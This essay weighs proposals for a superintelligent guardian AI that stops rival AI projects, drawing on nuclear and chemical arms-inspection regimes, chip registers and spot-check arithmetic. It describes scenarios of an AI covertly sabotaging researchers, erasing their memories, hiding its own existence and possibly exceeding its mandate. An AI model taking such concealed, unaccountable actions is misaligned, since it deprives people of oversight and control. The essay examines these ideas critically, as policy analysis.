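# Declared inspection regimes as a model for an openly acknowledged AI guardian

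## The idea of an AI guardian that inspects openly

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would be "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*). Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction. It might also obey its makers perfectly and so give them power over everyone else. Most work on the problem is about how to give a single AI system acceptable goals or how to confine it. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call such measures local and object that they do not determine what happens elsewhere. Making one laboratory's AI safe does not prevent a careless laboratory in another country from building an unsafe one.

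The simplest global remedy is prohibition. In late 2025, about 68,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, reports this figure and notes the obvious difficulty that states do not want to miss the benefits of AI while others gain them. Hendrycks and colleagues put more trust in deterrence, arguing that the major powers already hold one another back through the threat of sabotage, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by strikes on data centres.

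Other writers would give the job to a guardian, a superintelligent AI whose task includes preventing the creation of a rival superintelligence. It would have to find and stop rival AI projects, meaning any effort by a state, a company or a group to build an AI that could match or displace it. The idea is attractive because a ban needs an enforcer that can recognise a violation and act in time, and a superintelligence should be better at both than any ministry. The drawback is that somebody must first build a superintelligence, which the ban forbids.

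### Gatekeeper, protector god and nanny

The cleanest version of this idea is the "gatekeeper" that the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines in *Life 3.0*, a superintelligence with the single goal of interfering as little as necessary to prevent another superintelligence. Its builders would make this goal survive the machine's self-improvement. The gatekeeper would use the least intrusive surveillance available to look for attempts to build a rival, and would respond in the mildest way that worked. It might begin by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination. If some researchers carried on regardless, it would discourage them, then distract them, and as a last resort sabotage their work. It would leave everything else to humanity, including the freedom to cause great suffering or go extinct. Tegmark expects critics to say that such a machine would permanently block technological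 progress, and might trap humanity in the Solar System if settling the cosmos requires superintelligent help.

Tegmark expects a public argument over whether to build the gatekeeper, so people would presumably know that it existed. But he suggests that its sabotage could go almost unnoticed, for example if it used nanotechnology to erase researchers' memories of their own progress. A citizen could therefore know that there was a gatekeeper without knowing what it had done or to whom.

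Tegmark's "protector god" is nearly all-knowing and tries to make human lives go well, but it hides so thoroughly that many people doubt it exists. To do both, it monitors all human activities closely and intervenes through small nudges whose results look like luck, such as a dictator dying of a stroke or an accidental nuclear war being averted. Tegmark describes the drawbacks of concealment. The machine must let some preventable suffering happen, much as British codebreakers in the Second World War let some convoys sail into attacks they knew about to avoid revealing what they could read. It may also hold back human technology to keep its own far enough ahead to escape detection. Concealment probably also requires more monitoring, since the machine has to know who might notice it.

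*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises Tegmark's twelve futures. It was written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. In one future, the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows about the AI, but it runs all of society under strict rules. In another, "1984", there is no guardian, and a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. The list has no separate entry for a guardian with a narrow task and open methods, though the gatekeeper's definition does not rule one out.

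Six years before Tegmark's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something broader. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine about as far above humans as humans are above apes, connected to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the physical world. It would also control a huge force of robots and be linked to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and preventing technologies that threaten its other goals. It would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI. The nanny is meant to buy time before the "Singularity", the runaway change that Goertzel expects once machines far outstrip human minds. The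 journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

Goertzel's case for surveillance starts from the premise that nobody can practicably halt technological progress. As it continues, he argues, individuals and small groups can do greater damage with less money and skill, while human institutions become less able to monitor what is going on. He also thinks that a limited nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could safely take humanity all the way to a good Singularity, and that a permanent freeze on technology would be undesirable. If all that is right, a powerful and temporary overseer looks like the least bad choice. He concedes the idea is "odious", and compares it to government, which he also finds odious but necessary.

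Critics worry that the developers might secretly build in an override for themselves, and Goertzel answers that an open, international and democratic process would make this less likely. His answer supports openness while the nanny is being built, but it doesn't settle whether people could later see how the nanny used its cameras. Asked how the nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, he compares it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison helps him less than he supposes, because the supervisor can see the whole room, and the dispute is over whether the guardian needs to see that much.

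Turchin and colleagues report a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving nearly all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. If they are right, the nanny would not give researchers more time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve most of them before the nanny could be safe.

Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, tries to escape this objection by lowering the intelligence of the machine. He assumes that a self-improving superintelligence cannot be made safe, so he assigns the policing to narrow AI, software that is strong at particular tasks and relies on large amounts of data. His system is therefore not strictly a guardian, because it is not superintelligent. In his scenario, a nuclear superpower, probably through its intelligence service, gains a decisive advantage with narrow AI, uses it to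 take over the world, and sets up what he calls "AI Police". It then either bans advanced AI research or lets it advance slowly along some safe path. Turchin calls the result a global surveillance state. He does not recommend the plan, finds nothing good about it, and would much prefer that countries formed a peaceful committee under the United Nations, though he thinks even that committee would need AI Police to monitor dangerous research.

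### How much watching?

These proposals differ widely on how much surveillance the guardian needs, and none of them really works the question out. Tegmark's gatekeeper uses the least intrusive surveillance possible, but how much that is depends on what a rival AI project requires. It might mean watching a few thousand buildings if such a project needs a building full of specialised chips and the electricity of a small town, or every flat if a clever group could do it at home on ordinary computers. Goertzel simply assumes worldwide surveillance. Turchin wants no blind spots, yet he starts with something much closer to inspection, placing instruments in every research centre that could do the forbidden work. He then moves on to predicting which individuals might offend from their social network activity, and gives little argument for that step.

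The speed of light offers little protection against blanket watching, that is, continuous monitoring of people and places in general, without a declared list of sites or a specific suspicion. Tegmark notes that a signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back, which is a long time for a small, fast AI, so a planet-sized mind would be wasteful if it tried to settle every local matter from the centre. This seems to favour restraint, but it concerns giving orders. Cameras with local software could do the watching and pass on only what mattered.

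The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a system of "freedom tags", according to Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper. People would wear the tags like necklaces, and cameras facing in several directions would send recordings to centres where AI monitors the data. Bostrom told the newspaper that his paper on the subject does not exactly argue for mass surveillance, but observes that a general capacity to protect civilisation from certain technologies would require extremely effective preventive policing, backed by mass surveillance. His claim covers every technology that might devastate the world, including those that a single person could use. A guardian's task is narrower, so narrower surveillance may be enough.

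### The proposal in steps

Suppose, then, that the guardian is acknowledged, meaning that its existence and its task are public, and that it works as arms inspectors do. The arrangement would have these steps:

1. Everyone knows about the guardian: what it is for, and what its mandate allows. The mandate is the written limits on where it may look, what it may keep and what it may do with what it learns.
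2. Everyone who runs a facility of certain kinds must declare it. Large data centres are the obvious candidates, and chip factories may be another.
3. The guardian checks the declared facilities within fixed limits, which cover such things as the number of visits, the instruments it may install and the records it may read.
4. It looks anywhere else only on stated grounds, so that the party concerned, or a court, can examine those grounds and dispute them.
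5. It stops whatever breaks the rule against rival AI projects.

Steps two to four make up a declared inspection regime, in which the inspected party lists its relevant sites and items and inspectors check that list under agreed limits. Human inspectors already do this with uranium and chemicals. The superintelligence matters most at the last step and in judging what it finds during the others. Whether a machine that powerful would respect the limits in steps three and four is a separate and serious problem.

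In a city of half a million people with two large data centres, a guardian that relies on blanket watching sees through half a million cameras, because anybody might be building a rival. Its records include a teacher's quarrel with her husband and a journalist's meeting with a source. Under the declared regime, the owners of the two data centres tell the guardian how many chips they have and what the chips are doing. The guardian visits, counts the chips and checks the owners' records against the machines, but it cannot see into the teacher's home. If a disused warehouse on the edge of the city starts to draw as much power as a data centre, and nobody has declared it, the guardian gives this as its reason for asking to go in.

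The difference in scale could be very large. Turchin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world had about 200 chip factories and thousands of large data centres, supercomputers, scientific centres and internet hubs. By comparison, there are about eight billion people. But they also warn that the world may already have enough computers, including graphics cards, to create an advanced AI, even if these are not yet in the right configuration. The declared regime works only as long as a dangerous project needs something large or rare enough to list.

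Much depends on the declaration, which is the inspected party's formal statement of its relevant sites, items and activities. It is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. Suppose a company declares three data centres with 10,000 chips in each. An inspector who visits all three and counts 10,000 chips in each has good evidence that the declaration is correct. She has learned almost nothing about whether it is complete, because she would not have visited a fourth data centre that the company left out. That data centre would be an undeclared site, meaning a place where relevant activity happens but which is missing from the declaration. Checking correctness is a bounded task because inspectors only have to check what is listed, whereas checking completeness means ruling out relevant activity everywhere else. The temptation to go back to watching everybody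 is therefore strongest when checking completeness.

### Three regimes to learn from

The oldest of the three models is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and place all their nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. Each state keeps records of its material, and inspectors check them against what is physically there. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which requires them to report more and gives inspectors wider access. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers don't have to place all their material under safeguards, and they open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer.

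The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member without exception. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Members must declare any chemical weapons and weapons plants, as well as civilian factories that handle certain chemicals, since many of those chemicals have innocent uses. In this respect the convention is the closest precedent for an AI regime, whose inspectors would spend most of their time in ordinary businesses. A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any location, declared or not.

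New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. It required each side to tell the other what weapons it had and where, and to admit the other's inspectors for a fixed number of visits a year, with no international agency involved. Both sides also relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception. The treaty remains useful as a record of how two adversaries with a great deal to hide checked each other's most dangerous weapons without unrestricted access to each other's territory.

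| | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the party declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it; more under the Additional Protocol | Chemical weapons, weapons plants, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals | Long-range missiles, bombers, launchers, deployed warheads and bases |
| Who inspects | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors | Each side inspects the other |
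| What triggers a visit | A routine schedule, or questions about a declaration | A routine schedule or selection of plants, or a member's request for a challenge inspection | One side's choice of a declared site, within a yearly quota |
| Still in force? | Yes | Yes | No, expired 5 February 2026 |

Turchin and colleagues consider a human agency for AI modeled on the IAEA. They say it would need much tighter and faster controls than the IAEA has, along with the power to use force, and would in practice be a world government built to contain AI. They expect little support for such a body unless a spectacular AI accident came first. An AI guardian might well supply the speed and force that human inspectors lack, but this would not secure the consent of states. The states in all three regimes chose to join, and each treaty lets a party withdraw on about three months' notice if it judges that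 extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A guardian could hardly offer the same terms, since the state most eager to leave might be the one with a rival AI project to finish.

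## Declarations, data exchange and spot checks

A list of data centres goes out of date whenever someone moves a rack of chips, and inspectors can rarely visit every address on it. Any declared inspection regime therefore has to specify how often the owner updates the list and how many entries inspectors check. The United States and Russia specified both in great detail in New START.

This system took decades to develop. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, so instead of banning all nuclear tests, they banned only the kinds that each side could detect from outside. Their 1972 missile treaties also relied entirely on satellites and other national technical means. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the later system to the negotiations of the 1980s. That system is based on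 regular exchanges of data about every item the treaty limits, and inspectors check a selection of those data. The parties track each item from the day it enters the accounts until its owner destroys or converts it.

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

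The warhead figure was the hardest to check. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many were on it. Counting launchers therefore gave an upper limit on warheads but not necessarily the true number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. New START counted the warheads on each missile, so inspectors had to examine the missiles in person. The exception was bombers, which each counted as one warhead because neither side keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day and a true count would have been zero. Warheads in storage did not count.

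### Keeping the list current

Each side had to hand over its first full set of data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, and then update all of it every six months. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government wrote for the Senate, describes the notifications required between updates. If a missile moved to another base or came out of its silo for maintenance, its owner had five days to report the change, with the date, the coordinates and the missile's identifier. A missile in transit between two declared facilities had to arrive within 30 days. Before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, its owner had to give 48 hours' notice so that the other side could watch by satellite. Each government sent these messages through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, an office it keeps for such communications.

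The five-day rule did not apply to warheads. A party could add warheads to a missile or remove them without reporting the change until the next six-monthly update. The database's warhead count, the figure that mattered most, could therefore be months out of date, and inspectors depended on a briefing from their hosts when they arrived.

Every missile and heavy bomber also carried a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. The owner applied it with its own technology and chose its size, but could never change it. Suppose a party has 50 missiles but declares 40. An inspector who finds 40 missiles at the declared base has no reason for suspicion. But if she ever finds a missile whose number is not in the database, or belongs to a missile at another base, the owner must explain the discrepancy. A cheat could put the same number on two missiles, but would then have to make sure that inspectors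 never saw both in locations that conflicted with the database.

The treaty also defined when weapons joined and left the list, using events that an outsider could hope to observe. A new missile counted once it left the factory, a silo once its door was first in place and closed, and a bomber once its airframe left the assembly building. To remove a bomber from the list, the owner could cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, and then had to leave the pieces where satellites could see them for 60 days. Closed bases stayed in the database, and inspectors could return to check that nobody had reopened them.

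### How a team counted the warheads on one missile

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, missile submarines and nuclear-armed bombers. Eight were Type Two inspections, at sites that held only non-deployed weapons or at former bases.

The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out a detailed timetable for a Type One visit. The team landed at an agreed point of entry and had four hours to name the base it wanted to see. Within one hour of that deadline, restrictions took effect at the base. No missile could leave, nor could any closed vehicle big enough to hide one. Submarines had to stay in the waters around the base, and nobody could begin to mount or remove warheads.

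At the base, the inspectors picked one missile. If it stood in a silo, they used satellite navigation to check that the silo's coordinates matched the database, so that their hosts could not take them to a different one. They watched the silo door open, then watched the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, or the vehicle that carried it away. The crew could prepare the front section behind closed doors, but only after the inspectors had searched the room for other warheads, and the inspectors watched or sealed the exits. The crew could also cover each warhead separately. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects from no more than five metres away and compare the total with the number declared for that missile. Afterwards, the inspectors could search the room again in case the crew had removed a warhead.

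Some of the objects on a missile are decoys or ballast. If the hosts said that an object was not nuclear, they had to satisfy the inspectors of it, and they could do so with a neutron detector. For an object taken off the missile, the procedure was as follows. The hosts measured the background radiation twice and took the average, B. They then measured the object twice. If the object's average was no higher than

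B + 4√B

it passed. With a background of 100 counts, for example, the limit was 140. Random counts of this kind scatter by about the square root of their average, and a margin of four square roots gives a harmless object only about one chance in 30,000 of failing by bad luck. The inspectors learned whether the object gave off more neutrons than the empty air around it, and did not need to see inside.

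All this effort produced a single count for one missile, but both governments evidently thought it was worth having. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* of 2012 reports that each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011. By 1 February 2023, the official American tally stood at 328 on-site inspections, 25,449 notifications and 42 data exchanges. No inspections took place after March 2020, so the 328 fall within about nine years, which is almost exactly the full quota for both sides. Notifications had arrived at a rate of nearly six a day, or about 78 for every inspection. Most of what each side knew in detail came from the other side's own reports, and the inspections were meant to give it some reason to believe them.

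### Satellites and factory gates

National technical means gave a separate check on those reports. Article X of New START barred each party from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors, for instance by blinding or jamming them, and from using concealment that would impede verification. Each side accepted this because it wanted the same protection for its own. The article still allowed covers at missile bases and shelters against the weather, because banning these would have disrupted normal operations.

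Satellites and notifications were more useful together. An image of a missile leaving a factory means little if missiles leave all the time, but if the owner must announce each departure 48 hours ahead, an image of an unannounced departure is evidence of a violation.

But a satellite cannot see into a closed canister. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, therefore placed inspectors permanently at the gates of two factories. American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20. The plant still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed and whose first stage looked much the same from outside. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Each team could have up to 30 people. They had no right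 to roam the plant, but they watched the exits day and night and measured any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk the Americans could also X-ray the canisters.

This practice, known as portal monitoring, covers everything that leaves one site, so it needs no sampling. It also takes a great deal of staff time for a single site. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START I until that treaty expired in December 2009. New START relied instead on the 48-hour notice, identifiers and satellites.

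### The arithmetic of spot checks

Whether eighteen visits a year are enough to police a nuclear arsenal depends on how many entries in the declaration are false.

Suppose that a party declares N items, that d of them are false, and that inspectors check n items chosen at random. Any particular false item has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. If the false items escape more or less independently of one another, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. The chance P of catching at least one is therefore

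P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^d

and the number of checks needed for a given P is

n ≈ N × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/d)]

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one false declaration among 100 declared sites, inspectors need about 37 visits if five declarations are false and 90 if only one is. The first figure comes from the fifth root of 0.1, the allowed chance of missing all five. That root is about 0.63, and 1 − 0.63 is 0.37, or 37 of the 100 sites.

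| False declarations among 100 | Random visits for a 90% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 69 |
| 5 | 37 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 11 |

The formula slightly underestimates the chance of detection, because the false sites' chances of escaping a visit are not quite independent. An exact calculation for 37 visits and five false sites gives 90.7%, against 90.1% from the formula. More seriously, the formula assumes that inspectors always notice when a site they visit is false. If they notice only half the time, they need 74 visits for about the same chance of catching at least one of five false sites. If only one site is false, their chance of catching it is at most 50%, even if they visit all 100. Much of the procedure at the missile base, including the freeze on movements and the sealed exits, was meant to keep the assumption that inspectors always notice close to true.

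Sampling therefore works well when a party has to cheat in many places to gain much, as it did under New START. Suppose a party with 400 deployed missiles secretly puts two extra warheads on 40 of them. It gains 80 warheads, about 5% of its ceiling of 1,550. If the other side opens ten missiles a year at random, it has a 65% chance of finding an overloaded one within a year and 96% within three. A party that overloaded only four missiles would have about a 10% chance of being caught each year, but it would gain only eight warheads, which hardly matter against a ceiling of that size.

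Edward Warner, the US defence secretary's representative in the negotiations, made a similar case to the Senate in 2010. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, he argued that cheating was less likely because each side knew the other could find discrepancies between reports and reality.

Supporters of New START sometimes oversold its inspection numbers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mullen as saying that the treaty allowed almost twice as many inspections per facility each year as START I. New START allowed 18 inspections for 35 Russian sites, while START I allowed 28 for 70, so the increase per site was less than 30%. The rate almost doubles only if each Type One inspection counts as two. The Center counts them this way because each one gathered data that had taken two visits under START I. That is fair as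 a measure of the information collected, but it does not help with sampling, because each inspection still covers only one base.

The formula covers only listed sites. A site missing from the list is not among the N, so its chance of selection is zero whatever n is. New START inspectors could look for undeclared missiles at a declared base, but they had no right to visit a place that had never been listed. Each side relied on its satellites and spies to monitor those places.

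### How New START ended

In March 2020, the two governments agreed to halt inspections because of the pandemic, but they kept exchanging data and notifications. Inspections never restarted, because Russia closed its sites to them in August 2022. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, Moscow said Western sanctions had kept its inspectors' aircraft out of foreign airspace and made visas and payments difficult, so that only the Americans could carry out inspections. The Arms Control Association reported that in November Russia also called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed problems with the treaty.

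By then nobody had counted the warheads on a Russian missile for more than two years. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department also found that Russia had probably been under the limit of 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess would not have been militarily significant, but Washington could no longer verify the number precisely. Satellites could still show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carried.

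On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, he said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia then stopped sending the treaty's notifications. The State Department's published totals for 1 March listed 1,419 American warheads and "Not provided" for Russia. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, and in June they agreed to keep notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from the 1980s.

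New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin had offered to respect the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but TASS reports that no official answer followed. Two days after the expiry, in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to stay within the old limits for six months while talks began, a period that ended in August. Lewis pointed out that the deal had no verification and no agreed definitions, so neither side could really hold the other to it. Mayhew and colleagues found that nothing had replaced the treaty as of April 2026. Each side still has its satellites, but the treaty's ban on interfering with them has also lapsed.

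Russia's stated complaint was about reciprocity, and whether or not it was sincere, New START did depend on reciprocity. Each party accepted foreign officers at its missile bases because its own officers could visit the other's. A guardian has no missile bases to open in return, so states that let it inspect their data centres would need another reason to cooperate and another way to check on the inspector.

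### A register of chips

In an AI regime, the nearest equivalent to a missile is probably the advanced chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on detecting secret data centres. They argue that covert data centres may be hard to find, and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so many smaller data centres can do the work of a large one. Chips, however, come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could watch.

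Their scheme first locates the chips, either through owners' reports and a physical count or by monitoring the factories. Inspectors must then keep the chips under observation, which they could do today with visits and security cameras. A more advanced method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, which is why the scheme emphasizes tamper-proofing.

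The daily running of such a register could follow New START. Each chip would get an identifier at the factory and enter the register when it left. The owner would report a sale or a move within a few days, and could remove a chip from the register only after destroying it in a way others could confirm. A painted serial number may be good enough for a missile, but anyone can copy the label on a chip, so the secret key might also have to serve as the identifier. Developers would also give notice before any training run above an agreed amount of compute, much as missile makers gave notice before a missile left the plant. An inspector who found such a run without a notice would have grounds to ask questions. A counterpart to Article X might forbid owners to disguise a site's power supply or cooling equipment, but still allow them to keep the machines indoors.

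Spot checks could be very effective here if inspectors sample chips rather than buildings. If a register lists 100 data centres and one entry is false, inspectors need to visit 90 centres to have a 90% chance of finding it, and a rival AI project might need only one large data centre. But suppose the same centres hold a million chips and somebody has diverted 10,000. An inspector who picks 230 chips at random from the register and asks to see them has a 90% chance of picking at least one that is missing. This works only if the owner cannot move chips to wherever the inspector is about to look, so the regime would need something like the one-hour freeze at missile bases.

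Inspectors can check a missile by counting its warheads, but finding a chip in its declared location does not show what it is being used for. The same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a rival to the guardian in the afternoon. Scher and Thiergart therefore discuss a second kind of record, in which a data centre logs what its chips have been doing and a verifier checks the log, partly by running some of the work again. The aim is to show that the unverified computing time is too little for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are equivalent to about 280 chips working all month. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this is difficult. The repeated work has to run on machines that both sides trust, and better algorithms or more widely distributed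 training could make even a small remainder dangerous.

A superintelligent guardian might not need to sample at all. New START had a quota of 18 visits because each one took time and money and put foreign officers inside a nuclear base. A guardian with instruments in every declared data centre could check every registered chip every hour, and could find one false entry in a hundred as easily as twenty. A quota would instead protect the owners from the inspector, and whoever wrote the mandate would have to decide how much certainty to give up for that protection. For example, a limit of 37 visits for 100 sites would leave a single false site undetected 63% of the time.

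The register would also be awkward to start, because owners have already bought millions of advanced chips without having to tell any inspector where they are. New START, by contrast, took effect after years of declarations and inspections under START I.

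## What is counted: nuclear material and computing power

Inspectors can count missiles, but they have to measure the plutonium in a chemical plant. It flows through pipes as a solution, leaves as a powder and sticks to the equipment on the way, so the owner can only declare what the instruments show. Computing power poses a similar problem, because a register of chips does not show how much work they have done. The IAEA has decades of experience in checking quantities that cannot be counted exactly.

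### How the IAEA balances the books

The agency's accounts begin with the material balance area, which is a plant or part of a plant where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area, the procedure is much like a shop's annual stocktaking:

1. The operator starts from the amount measured at the end of the previous period.
2. He adds everything that has come in since and subtracts everything that has gone out, including waste. The result is the amount that ought to be there.
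3. He stops the plant, cleans out the equipment as far as he can, and measures what is actually there. He sends the agency an itemised list of the material, with its type, quantity, form and location.
4. He subtracts the measured amount from the expected amount. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF.
5. Inspectors compare the list with the plant's records and measure some of the material themselves, in case the operator has falsified his figures.

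As a formula:

MUF = (opening inventory + inputs − outputs) − closing inventory

A plant that opens the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg should have 400 kg left. If the operator finds only 385 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 15 kg.

Those 15 kg may never have left the building. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, list the usual causes of such a gap, among them powder lodged in cracks and pores, scrap that is hard to measure, and incompetent operators. Two other causes are theft by an insider and diversion, in which a state secretly takes material from its own civilian plant to make weapons. Inspectors cannot tell from the balance alone which cause is responsible. They may raise a false alarm if they report a possible diversion before they are sure, but if they wait, they may be too late.

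Between measurements, the agency relies on seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. If inspectors measured a container in March and find its seal intact in June, they don't have to measure the contents again. Some reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, have seals on their tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the pools where the fuel is stored. But many of a plant's pipes, valves and pumps are out of reach of any seal or camera. Kuperman and colleagues therefore regard these devices as a useful addition to measurement, but no substitute for it.

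### How much may be missing, and for how long

The IAEA judges a discrepancy against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It also sets target times for detecting a diversion, based on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into finished bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) sets out the targets and the estimates behind them.

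| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

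The agency may allow itself longer in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

Cochran criticizes both sets of numbers. He argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. He notes that the one-month target is longer than a state would need to make the parts, so an inspectorate that met its target could still be late. Yet a month is too short for diplomacy, because it would hardly give the agency's staff time to report to their governing board, let alone give the board time to go to the UN Security Council. He adds that limited money and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the targets required.

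### What a yearly balance misses

In the 1970s, the IAEA's outside experts recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Material accounting falls far short of this standard at a large plant.

Take a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, and suppose that its measurements are uncertain by 1%. The standard error of the yearly balance is then 80 kg. Even if nothing is missing, the MUF will rarely be exactly zero, and in about one year in three it will be more than 80 kg off in one direction or the other. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors must ignore any apparent loss of less than 1.645 × 80, or 132 kg. For a real loss to push the balance over that line 95% of the time, it must exceed the line by another 132 kg. The smallest loss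 that the balance reliably reveals is therefore

3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

or about 33 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 246 kg, for a plant of this size.

A state that took less material would still run some risk of detection. Taking 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure, would have about a 26% chance of setting off the alarm. Taking 8 kg would have about a 6% chance, barely more than the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing.

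Taking inventory more often could make sudden losses easier to detect. The same plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and 1% of that is only 1.5 kg, so a weekly inventory might reveal a sudden loss of 5 kg. Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, showed in 1990 that weekly inventories could in principle detect the abrupt loss of one significant quantity. But taking inventory at a large plant takes about a week, so the plant would never run. Operators can instead estimate what is in the pipes while the plant is working, though one system for doing this at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%. A state could still take 8 kg over a year by removing about 150 grams a week.

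The IAEA concedes that it cannot meet its experts' goal at such plants, and it has adopted a weaker standard based on what its instruments can detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency changed the standard to fit the tools. The complaint is fair, but a standard that no inspector could meet would not have protected anyone either. The agency also wants other measures at Rokkasho, such as random inspections at short notice.

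An accident at Sellafield in England showed that accounting can be slow to detect a loss of nuclear material even when nobody is trying to hide it. In 2005 the operator of a reprocessing plant there discovered that a pipe had been leaking for months. About 190 kg of dissolved plutonium had escaped and collected inside the plant. Several safety detectors were faulty, so the first sign of trouble came from the accounts, eight months after the leak began. Workers took another month to find the leak. European inspectors had access to the same records and were supposed to detect a loss of 8 kg within a month.

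### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003, Japan announced that its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. This was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of the plutonium supposedly processed there.

Nobody had ever measured the expected amount. According to MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), the science ministry's paper on the case, the power stations used a computer program to calculate how much plutonium their used fuel contained. The Tokai plant made its first real measurement only after it had cut up and dissolved the fuel. The 206 kg was the gap between the calculation and the measurement, added up over 25 years. A working group from the government, the plant's operator and the IAEA looked for the causes, and by April they had cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg:

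| Where the 206 kg went | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
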